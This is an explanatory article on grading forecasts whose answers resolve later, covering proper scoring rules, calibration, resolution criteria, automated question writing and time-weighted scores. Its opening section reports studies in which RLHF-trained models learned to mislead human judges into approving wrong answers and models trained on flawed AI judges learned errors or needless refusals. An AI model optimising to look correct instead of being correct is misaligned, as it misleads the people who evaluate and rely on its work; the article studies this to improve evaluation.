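# Delayed-resolution scoring: grading answers to questions that cannot yet be verified

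## How a forecast is scored once the answer is known

Delayed-resolution scoring grades answers that nobody can check when they are given. A person or an AI model states a probability, and the grader records it, waits for the outcome, and computes a score from the two. Meteorologists developed the method for rain forecasts in the mid-twentieth century, and online forecasting tournaments use it today. It might also suit AI models, because people now ask them many questions whose answers nobody can look up.

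Suppose a model reads a published finding and gives it a 30% chance of replicating, meaning that another laboratory that repeats the study will get the same result. No one can tell today whether that was a good answer. It may be possible to tell in three years, after a second laboratory has run the study and a source named in advance has declared the result. That declaration is the question's resolution, and the three years are its horizon.

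### Judging today and judging later

Rather than wait three years for the outcome, most developers ask a person or a second AI model to rate the answer immediately. Such a judge can only see how good the answer looks, so a model trained on those ratings learns to produce answers that look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on tasks with known answers. They trained models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique of rewarding a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of, and then gave people a few minutes to decide whether an output was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised people's false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they judged correct, by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.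 Without the correct answers, the researchers could have mistaken these extra approvals for improvement.

Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports, from daily use, that models were improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful on hard-to-check work. This is one heavy user's impression of two Claude models that newer ones have since replaced. The author attributes the pattern to developers grading hard-to-check tasks badly during training, which is a guess, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues makes it a reasonable one.

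Using an AI judge does not solve the problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and varied the grader that supplied the reward. One AI judge, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. A model trained on that judge's verdicts gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for the same model trained with the answer key. Making the judge stricter introduced a different error. The strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and the model then refused to give 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known before training. This failure was not visible in the model's accuracy or overall refusal rate.

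Reviewers' scores change when they can see how an idea turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers spend about 100 hours each carrying out research ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI system. Reviewers who saw only the ideas gave the AI's an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the experts' 4.83. Reviewers who saw the finished projects, without knowing where the ideas came from, gave the AI's 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. With so few projects, the experts' final lead could be due to chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. The later scores are still opinions, but they are opinions about experimental results.

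Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar gap in training. They trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose while the customer's true utility, which counts a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, fell below zero. When the simulated customer rated the assistant only after learning something about how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and utility rose together. A language model generated both the customers and the outcomes, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive that immediate ratings create than about real shoppers.

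### What makes a scoring rule proper

Forecasts are scored by a fixed formula, without a judge's opinion. The model commits to a number in advance, and the formula compares it with the outcome to produce a score. The choice of formula matters because a bad one gives forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were often "playing the system", since it can be easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather.

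Some simple formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, with higher scores better. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus tests this rule on the roll of a fair die. Someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance expects a better score from reporting 5%. The same problem arises with the replication question. A model whose estimate is 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 if it reports 30%, 0.66 if it reports 10%, and 0.70 if it reports 0%, which means the finding is certain not to replicate.

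Right-or-wrong marking, which many benchmarks use to grade language models, is cruder still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 or 0 for an answer and always 0 for "I don't know", some answer has a better expected mark than abstaining, however unsure the model is. On the replication question, the model would say "no" and be marked correct 70% of the time, but its answer would not show whether it had been 70% or 99% sure. Yue and Vance's reward improves on this by giving half a mark for "I don't know", so that answering is worthwhile only when the model is more likely right than wrong, but the response still shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below one half.

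A proper scoring rule is designed to elicit the probability a forecaster believes. Let q be that probability, p the probability they report, and y the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score here is a loss, so lower is better. The rule is proper if, for every q, reporting p = q minimizes the expected loss under q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. That paper treats scores as rewards, so higher is better.

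The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². To see that it is strictly proper, take the expectation under the forecaster's own belief. With probability q the answer is yes and the loss is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it is no and the loss is p². So

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2pq + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last line comes from adding and subtracting q². Its first term, q(1 − q), is the expected penalty due to uncertainty, and the forecaster cannot change it because it does not contain p. The second term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score.

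The other common choice is the log score, whose loss is −log p if the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. With natural logarithms, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) show in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the expected loss of any proper score splits in the same way into an entropy (the loss that remains under an honest report) and a divergence (the extra loss from reporting something else).

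### The 30% forecast, worked through

For a model that believes the finding has a 30% chance of replicating, the losses come out as follows.

| Report | Brier loss if it replicates | Brier loss if it fails | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Forecasters minimize their expected loss under both rules by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is 30% but reports 10%, perhaps because a confident dismissal impresses readers, the expected Brier loss rises by (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04 and the expected log loss rises by about 0.154.

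The two rules rank the dishonest reports differently, however. Under the Brier score, 0.10 and 0.50 are equally bad because they are equally far from 0.30, but under the log score 0.10 is a good deal worse. If the lower report is 0.12 instead, it scores better than 0.50 under the Brier score but still worse under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this happens generally. In the long run every strictly proper score ranks the ideal forecaster first, but different scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. The choice of rule therefore matters in practice, because all real forecasters are imperfect.

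Much of the difference between the Brier and log scores comes from how they treat extreme probabilities. The Brier loss is at most 1, so a single bad forecast cannot outweigh a long record. The log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite loss, which is why Metaculus restricts reports on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not. A grader who worries most about confident errors therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

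### Calibration, and how little one outcome shows

Suppose the finding fails to replicate. The forecast of 30% then has a loss of 0.09, and a forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.01. If 30% was the right probability, the worse forecast will get the better score seven times in ten. The failure doesn't refute the 30% forecast either, since that forecast implies a 70% chance of failure.

The honest report pulls ahead only over many questions. Suppose both models forecast a series of unrelated findings, each with a 30% chance of replicating. The honest model reports 30% every time and the other reports 10%. Each replication puts the honest model 0.32 ahead and each failure sets it back 0.08, so it leads once more than a fifth of the findings have replicated. After ten questions, it has about a 62% chance of being ahead, a 23% chance of being level and a 15% chance of being behind. It takes 84 questions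 before the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from luck. The 20-point error in this example is large, and smaller errors take far more questions to detect.

Graders can also check a forecaster's calibration, but only across many forecasts with known outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the findings given a 30% chance of replicating do replicate.

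Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. Imagine 100 findings, of which 30 will replicate. One model gives every finding a 30% chance. Another gives 40 of them a 60% chance and the other 60 a 10% chance, and 24 of the first group and 6 of the second replicate. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's forecasts help users decide which findings to trust. Its average Brier loss is also lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.21 for the first model. Gneiting and Raftery call the quality that the first model lacks sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and say that a forecaster should aim for as much sharpness as calibration permits.

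Brier made the same point with ten actual rain forecasts. His version of the score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which makes it twice the modern score, so the figures here are half of his. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is (0.2 − 0.3)². The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095.

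### Waiting does not spoil the incentive

The proof holds whether the answer arrives tomorrow or in ten years, because it uses only q, the forecaster's belief when reporting, and y, the eventual answer. If q is 30%, a model minimises its expected Brier loss by reporting 30% in either case. The grader can also give distant questions less weight, as long as the discount is fixed beforehand, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which forecast minimises it.

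But the discount must not depend on the answer, and on real questions it can. Metaculus, which averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. If the average covered only the days before resolution, an early "yes" would give those first days extra weight, and forecasters could gain by reporting nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over all the days up to the scheduled closing date and counts the days after an early resolution as zeros.

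Scoring for the replication question could go wrong in the same way. Suppose laboratories publish successful replications quickly and failed ones late, and the grader gives late outcomes half weight. A model that estimates a 30% chance of replication then does best by reporting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 46%. This happens because the length of the delay, and therefore the weight, depends on the answer, not because of the delay itself.

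The proof makes other assumptions. The forecaster must care about the expected loss itself, not a prize that depends on it nonlinearly. Metaculus acknowledges that its tournament prizes, which grow with the square of a forecaster's total score, give people with totals near zero a slight reason to exaggerate, though it thinks they can safely ignore this. The forecast must not influence the outcome. If a low forecast discourages laboratories from attempting the replication properly, the model's score partly reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome. Finally, the y in the formula must be the true answer.

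### Slow, biased and absent resolution

The method's practical problems arise when that last assumption fails, when y never becomes available, or when y arrives too late.

When resolution is slow, the forecast remains honest, but the score comes too late to be of much use. If a replication takes three years, the developer will have to decide whether to trust the model before learning how good its answer was, and will probably have retired the model by then.

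Resolution may be biased, meaning that the recorded outcomes differ systematically from the true ones. This can happen because the source gets individual answers wrong, as when an AI judge stands in for the laboratory, or because some kinds of answer are more likely to be recorded than others. A strictly proper score does not correct for a faulty source, because it rewards forecasters for reporting their probability of the recorded outcome. If a judge wrongly labels 20% of the findings that would fail as "replicates", and makes no other mistakes, a model that assigns a 30% probability to replication should expect that label with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Reporting 0.44 then minimizes its expected loss. A grader who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score for them. A grader who does not know them is training the model to predict the judge, which is the problem that waiting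 for the answer was meant to solve.

A question may also never resolve, in which case the loss cannot be calculated, however long one waits, because the outcome y is missing. Perhaps no laboratory ever repeats the study, or no event could settle the question. Experts can disagree indefinitely, for example, about whether a plan for AI safety research rests on a sound idea. This gap is serious because judgement on the spot is also weakest for such questions. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, human approval is no sign of correctness on research tasks that people find hard to supervise.

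A question can have more than one of these problems. A replication might take six years and then use too few subjects to give a reliable answer. But the remedies differ, and a fix for one problem can worsen another. For example, asking about an earlier event to get a faster answer can easily make bias worse if that event is a poor guide to the one that matters.

### What a proper score leaves out

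Even when a question is resolved promptly and accurately, a proper score measures only the probability assigned to the answer, not whether the question was a good one to ask. A model free to pick its own questions would therefore score best by picking ones with obvious answers. An honest, well-informed forecaster has an expected Brier loss of about 0.01 on an event with a 1% chance, against 0.21 on the replication question. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Meteorologists often try to adjust for difficulty by measuring the improvement over a simple reference forecast, but these "skill scores" are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

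The score depends only on p and y, so it ignores the reasons for a forecast. One model may forecast 30% because the original study had few subjects and a barely significant result, and another because of the title's wording, and both will get the same loss on that question. Over a few hundred findings, the second model's habit will probably raise its average loss, since titles are a poor guide to replication. But a scientist deciding whether to build on one particular finding would want to know whether the small sample really is the problem, and the loss of 0.09 or 0.49 that arrives three years later does not show that.

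## Turning an answer into a question that can resolve

A proper score needs a probability and an outcome, but most people who consult an AI model ask for advice and get paragraphs in reply. Before a grader can score such a reply, someone has to pick out the claims that could turn out true or false, get the model's probability for each, and decide in advance when and how each will resolve.

### From a recommendation to a list of claims

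Suppose a laboratory is considering a two-year research programme that builds on the finding with the 30% chance of replicating. It asks the model for advice, and the model recommends repeating the original study first. The recommendation contains six claims.

| Claim | Question that could resolve | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The finding will probably not hold up | Will a large independent replication find the effect by the end of 2029? | 30% |
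| A replication is affordable | If the laboratory pays for one, will it cost less than $200,000? | 85% |
| Other groups will keep relying on the finding | Will a named database list at least 50 new citations by the end of 2028? | 60% |
| The small sample is the main reason for doubt | None | – |
| Starting the programme now would waste two years | None | – |
| Replicating first is the best use of the money | None | – |

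The cost question resolves only if the laboratory pays for a replication. Otherwise the grader annuls it, so it doesn't count towards anyone's score.

No outcome would settle the claims in the bottom half of the table. A failed replication would fit the small-sample explanation, but it would fit a faulty measurement in the original study just as well. To test whether starting now wastes two years, the laboratory would have to ignore the advice, and even then it could only guess what it would have achieved otherwise. Whether replication is the best use of the money depends on projects that the laboratory never tried and on how much it values their results. The recommendation depends mostly on these claims. A good record on the other three claims would show that the model gets the relevant facts right, which is some reason to trust its advice, but the advice could still give those facts the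 wrong weight.

The score depends partly on how the list is made. The model has to supply the probabilities, because a grader who reads "probably" as 70% is scoring a guess about what the model meant. But the model should not choose the claims, since it could fill the list with safe ones. The laboratory is better placed to choose them because it knows which facts would change its decision. It should choose them before any outcomes arrive and check for overlap. If four claims all depend on whether the finding holds up, an average over them counts that one result four times.

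### Writing the rule

The answer "The finding will probably not hold up" is too vague to resolve. It could be rewritten as "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 (UTC), will a laboratory independent of the original authors publish a replication with at least 400 subjects that finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction?" The grader also needs to name a source, such as a particular registry of replications, and say how the question resolves if two replications disagree.

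In *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, FutureSearch advises writers to decide what event counts and to name the document that would prove it. Ordinary words can cause disputes years later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100. By late 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

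The most important rule for the replication question covers the case where nobody runs the study. If the grader counts that as "no", the answer depends partly on whether any laboratory attempts the study. A model that assigns a 50% chance to a qualifying attempt, and a 30% chance of success if there is one, should report 15%. If the grader annuls the question, the model should report 30%. Someone who sees the 15% without knowing the rule would think the model's confidence in the finding is much lower than it is.

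Finally, the grader has to store the record and not change it, because anyone who can reword a question after the outcome can make a bad forecast look good. The record should include the question and its rules, the probability, the date, the exact version of the model, and the information the model had. Metaculus has a question template with fields for primary and secondary sources, fine print, and a log of changes with dates and usernames. A grader who wants stronger protection can publish a cryptographic hash of the record, a short string computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character.

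### Mixed results and fractional resolution

Some results are unclear even under careful rules. A replication might find an effect in the right direction but less than half as large as the original. A model might assign a 30% chance to a clear success, 20% to a mixed result like this one, and 50% to a clear failure. The probability of success it should report to minimize its expected loss then depends on how the grader treats the mixed result.

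| Grader's treatment of a mixed result | Best report |
|---|---|
| Counts it as "no" | 30% |
| Counts it as "yes" | 50% |
| Counts it as half | 40% |
| Annuls the question | 37.5% |

The last figure is 0.3/0.8, the chance of success given that the question resolves. All four reports honestly reflect the same model beliefs, so the forecaster needs to know how non-resolution will be treated before giving a number.

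Counting a mixed result as half is an example of fractional resolution, in which the outcome can be any number f between 0 and 1. The Brier loss becomes (p − f)², and a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting their expected value of f. A grader can also average the ordinary losses for yes and no, weighted by f and 1 − f, which gives f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². This equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f), and since the extra term does not contain p, the best report is the same. But a forecast of 50% on a question that resolves at half has a loss of 0 under the first formula and 0.25 under the second, so a grader should not mix the two in one average. The log score uses the same weights as the second formula, giving a loss of −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p).

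Fractional resolution lets the grader keep questions that would otherwise be dropped, but it changes what the probability means. A forecast of 50% could come from a model that assigns near certainty to a mixed result, or from one that assigns equal probability to clear success and clear failure. The grader also needs a rule for setting the fraction, such as using the share of the original study's measurements that replicate. If a judge chooses the fraction afterwards by intuition, the model has to predict the judge's choice as well as the experiment's result.

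### Who or what declares the answer

Official statistics are usually the easiest way to resolve a question, because a public body will publish the figure on a known date whether or not anyone has forecast it. But what an official body reports can differ from what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

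A later experiment can answer questions for which no statistics exist, including the replication question, but its result can be wrong. A study with 80% statistical power, a common target, misses one in five real effects of the size it was designed to find. The probability that a replication will succeed is therefore different from the probability that the finding is true.

Formal proof is the most reliable resolver where it applies, but hardly any of the claims in a research recommendation are mathematical. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its language, leaves little room for dispute if the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. A proof resolves "Is this conjecture true?" as "yes" and a disproof resolves it as "no", but if neither appears by the deadline, the question stays open. Asking "Will someone prove this by 2030?" guarantees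 an answer, but that question is partly about how much effort mathematicians put in.

All other questions are usually resolved by someone's judgement. A named person costs little and gives a definite answer, but has personal quirks and may die or lose interest. An expert panel reduces the effect of any one member's quirks and can replace members who leave. A question can also resolve to the fraction of the panel that votes yes, such as 0.6 for three votes out of five. However, a panel costs more, and members who share a wrong assumption will make the same mistake. The grader should hide the forecasts from the panel, because members who see them may shift their judgements towards them.

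A future AI model might be able to judge questions that no present expert can. The grader has to commit in advance to a model, or to a rule for choosing one, so that they can't later pick a model for its verdict. If the grader stores an existing model and its instructions, they can run it on the evidence available at the resolution date. That judge is no better than today's models, and a forecaster trained on its verdicts may learn its weaknesses. A rule could instead select whichever public model leads a named benchmark on 1 January 2030. That judge will probably be more capable, but nobody can test it beforehand, and it may share training data and blind spots with the model whose answers it is judging. Under either method, the verdict is a substitute for the actual outcome, so the judge's error rates matter as much as a human judge's would.

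### What Nick Bostrom's verdict would settle

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts. One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts.

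| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Because the question depends on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, its writers didn't have to define AGI. The 2030 version should be easy to resolve, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that it is in the next group of tournament questions due to resolve. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the superforecasters' median forecast will have a Brier loss of 0.98 and the AI experts' median a loss of 0.83. If he doesn't, both losses will be below 0.01. The 2100 version needs a fallback, since Bostrom was born in 1973.

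Those scores will measure how well the forecasters predicted Bostrom's judgment. His standard for AGI might be stricter or looser than theirs, or he might take a few years to decide. The forecasters knew this, and one team's written rationale, which Hadshar quotes, listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as an obstacle alongside the difficulty of building AGI.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the gap between verdict and event could be large. The median superforecaster in that survey gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation of similar size. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. If he would affirm AGI only in the survey's sense, his doing so by 2050 could not be more likely than AGI arriving by 2070. The superforecasters may have expected him to accept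 something less, or they may just have been inconsistent. Elsewhere in the survey, they gave extreme economic growth a slightly higher chance by 2070 than by 2100. The two AGI forecasts are also harder to compare because the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it as had forecast the Bostrom question.

The tournament also asked about advanced AI without relying on anyone's verdict. That question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, do well on a set of programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060. Two teams pointed out that a system might be capable of all four things while the question stayed open, because no developer had bothered to show that it could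 play an old video game. The checklist was also limited to abilities that people thought to list in 2022, while Bostrom could take account of others.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Writing and resolving questions by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to AI agents that could search the web. They started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent drew 14,073 rough questions from these, and another rewrote each question with definitions, dates and a source. Other agents then rated the rewritten questions, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating for quality, for clarity, and for whether an AI agent would be able to resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the rough questions.

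The agents wrote the questions in the autumn of 2025, with resolution dates up to 31 December. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. Both models came out after the agents had written the questions, so this tested future models as judges, although nobody had chosen the judges in advance.

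To check the system, a human forecaster carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random. Three needed annulment, two because the named source did not publish the required data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions were well formed and 3.9% would need annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But the 95% interval for the 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate, and a source has less time to disappear in three months than over the years that some Metaculus questions stay open. Outside experts were more critical. Of the 149 questions they read, they accepted 112, dismissed 25 as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

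The automatic resolver got four of the 100 questions wrong, which gives an estimated accuracy of about 95%. It gave the wrong yes-or-no answer to two and failed to annul the other two. Failure to annul looks like a consistent weakness. If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled five, all because of Opus 4.5. The Gemini copies tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. They also had difficulty establishing that something obscure had not happened. On a question about additions to a US sanctions list, they found no search results and wrongly concluded that there had been no additions.

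Even so, this accuracy is good enough to be useful. Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The questions also seem to measure skill. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.134, compared with 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster who predicted 29%, the overall rate of "yes" answers, for every question would have scored about 0.207. But by January a careful person could have looked up nearly all of the answers, so AI models' ability to do this clerical work is little evidence that they can judge whether a research plan is sound.

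### Scoring one free-form answer

Many useful questions ask for a name rather than a yes or no. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on OpenForesight, a dataset of about 52,000 such questions that they generated from news articles. One example asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each question comes with a source, a date and a required form of answer. The forecaster gives one answer and its probability, and another AI model decides whether that answer means the same as the correct one. When the researchers checked these decisions manually, at least 95% were right.

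The ordinary Brier score would not work here. If a model is scored only on whether it knows its answer is right, it can name someone absurd, give a probability of 0%, and receive a perfect loss of 0. Chandak and colleagues instead start from the version of the Brier score for several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all of them, and assume that the forecaster gives every unnamed answer a probability of zero. If the named answer is right, the loss is (1 − p)². If it is wrong, the loss is 1 + p², where the 1 is the penalty for having given the true answer no chance. For a forecaster who believes that the named answer has probability q of being right,

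expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)(1 + p²)

= 1 − q² + (p − q)².

The last term is again zero only for an honest report. The rest, 1 − q², is smallest when q is largest, so the forecaster also does best by naming the answer they think most likely. A 60% favourite has an expected loss of 0.64, a 20% outsider 0.96, and an absurd name the maximum of 1. (Chandak and colleagues subtract the loss from 1 and treat the result as a reward.)

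They concede that the zero-probability assumption is "technically incorrect", since a forecaster who gives one answer a 50% chance must think that something else could happen. Ideally, they write, the forecaster would list every answer it considers possible, and the shortcut loses that information. Suppose two models each give the favourite to become prime minister a 50% chance. The first also gives the favourite's main rival 40% and a third candidate 10%, while the second has no idea who the alternatives are. If the rival wins, both have a loss of 1.25 under the simplified score. With full lists, the first model's loss would be 0.62 and the second's would still be about 1.25.

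The method also depends on short answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with brief, non-numerical answers, usually a person or a place. Their filtering model still rejected 60% of the candidate questions, most often because the news article did not clearly establish the answer. They excluded long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A page of analysis can be right about the event, get the cause wrong and omit the main risk, so it cannot be graded by matching it to a single correct answer. Splitting it into claims, as with the laboratory's recommendation, makes each probability scorable, but the overall grade then depends on who chose the claims and how they were weighted.

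### When the question that resolves is not the one that mattered

Every step in this process favours questions that are easy to settle. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question, and offers as a clearer one what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The second question will probably resolve without an argument, but a country can score badly for decades without collapsing, so the answer would tell someone worried about collapse little. Metaculus also asks question writers to make sure that the headline matches the scope of the resolution criteria. This lets readers see that the question has changed, but the original one still goes unanswered.

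Bosse and colleagues built the same preference into their system. In their instructions to the agent that rewrites questions, they suggest asking whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether the two will go to war. A naval blockade could start a war without meeting that condition. They describe faithfulness to the original question as desirable but put clear resolution first. They did not measure how often rewriting changed a question's meaning, so a question can be among the 96% that were well formed and still fail to capture what the original was about.

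Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend mixing questions that are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. For the easy ones, they look for groups of early indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, so that each adds new information.

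Good indicators can be hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions resolving by 2030 that would explain why people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close that gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

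The laboratory is in a better position because it will probably drop the programme if a large replication fails, so the narrow question covers much of what it needs to know. One way to tell these situations apart is to estimate, before the question resolves, how much each possible answer would change the decision. If neither answer would change it much, the question is not worth a three-year wait, however cleanly it resolves.

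## What waiting costs, and testing on the past instead

People put less work into a forecast when the reward is far off. An AI model runs the same computation however long the wait is, but its developer may replace the model before the score arrives.

### Distant rewards and replaced models

Suppose a payment loses 10% of its value to a forecaster with each year of delay. It keeps about 73% after three years and about 35% after ten. In the replication example, an honest report of 30% had an expected Brier loss 0.04 lower than a report of 10%. If the score arrives in ten years, that gain is worth as much as a gain of 0.014 today.

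Honesty still gives the best expected score when payment is delayed, but the reward is worth less and a good forecast takes just as much effort. Suppose a grader pays $1,000 for each point of Brier loss avoided, and reading the original study would reduce the loss by 0.04. Reading it is worth $40 if the grader pays immediately and $14 if the grader pays in ten years, so a forecaster who values the reading time at $25 will read the study in the first case and guess in the second. The grader could make up the difference by paying almost three times as much, if the forecaster trusts the grader to still be there in ten years.

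By the time an AI model's forecasts can be scored, people may no longer use the model. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a live benchmark that asks only about events that have not happened yet, with horizons from seven days to ten years. The first models tested included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their developers replaced both long ago, but the models' ten-year forecasts will not resolve until the mid-2030s.

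By then, the scores may still help evaluate a method, such as a way of training a model or searching for evidence, if later systems use it too. But the method's effect on the scores is hard to isolate. A team that changes its bot's prompt during a live tournament waits months for the result, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) points out that the news, the questions and the rival bots all change in the meantime. The team cannot go back and run the old prompt for comparison.

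### Scoring forecasts that change over time

During a long wait, a forecaster can revise the forecast, and the grader then has to turn many probabilities into one score. Most studies of forecasting tournaments average the daily Brier losses over the days on which a person had a forecast in place. This rewards lateness, because someone who says nothing until the evidence is in gets a good average from a few easy days. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a time-weighted Brier score instead:

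loss = Σ wₜ(pₜ − y)² / Σ wₜ

Here pₜ is the forecast on day t, and wₜ is that day's weight, which rises as the outcome approaches. In the linear version wₜ = t, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1. A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50%, which has a loss of 0.25. The score is strictly proper as long as the number of days does not depend on the answer. That dependence was the problem with Metaculus's Moon question.

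Suppose three people follow the replication question for three years, the grader takes one forecast a year, and the finding fails to replicate.

| Forecaster | Reports | Average over years with a forecast | Average, counting silence as 50% | Linear time weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the answer | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| Waits until the last year | none, none, 10% | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
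| Moves away from the answer | 10%, 20%, 30% | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

The late starter wins easily under the ordinary average and comes last under the other two.

Schuler and colleagues compared these scores on data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, which stayed open for 112 days on average. How the scores treated silent days mattered much more than the weights. The linear time-weighted score agreed almost perfectly with an unweighted score that also counts silence as 50% (a regression slope of 0.99), while the slopes between the ordinary Brier score and the scores that account for timing were only 0.63 to 0.69. Lessons in probability and working in teams improved ordinary Brier scores but had no detectable effect on the scores that account for timing.

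Schuler and colleagues recommend the linear version as the default, partly because it gave superforecasters the biggest lead. In their simulations, it also tracked forecasters' true skill more reliably than the ordinary score did. But the simulations assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier, and the linear version's advantage over the ordinary score disappeared when skill was unrelated to starting time and the other modelled traits.

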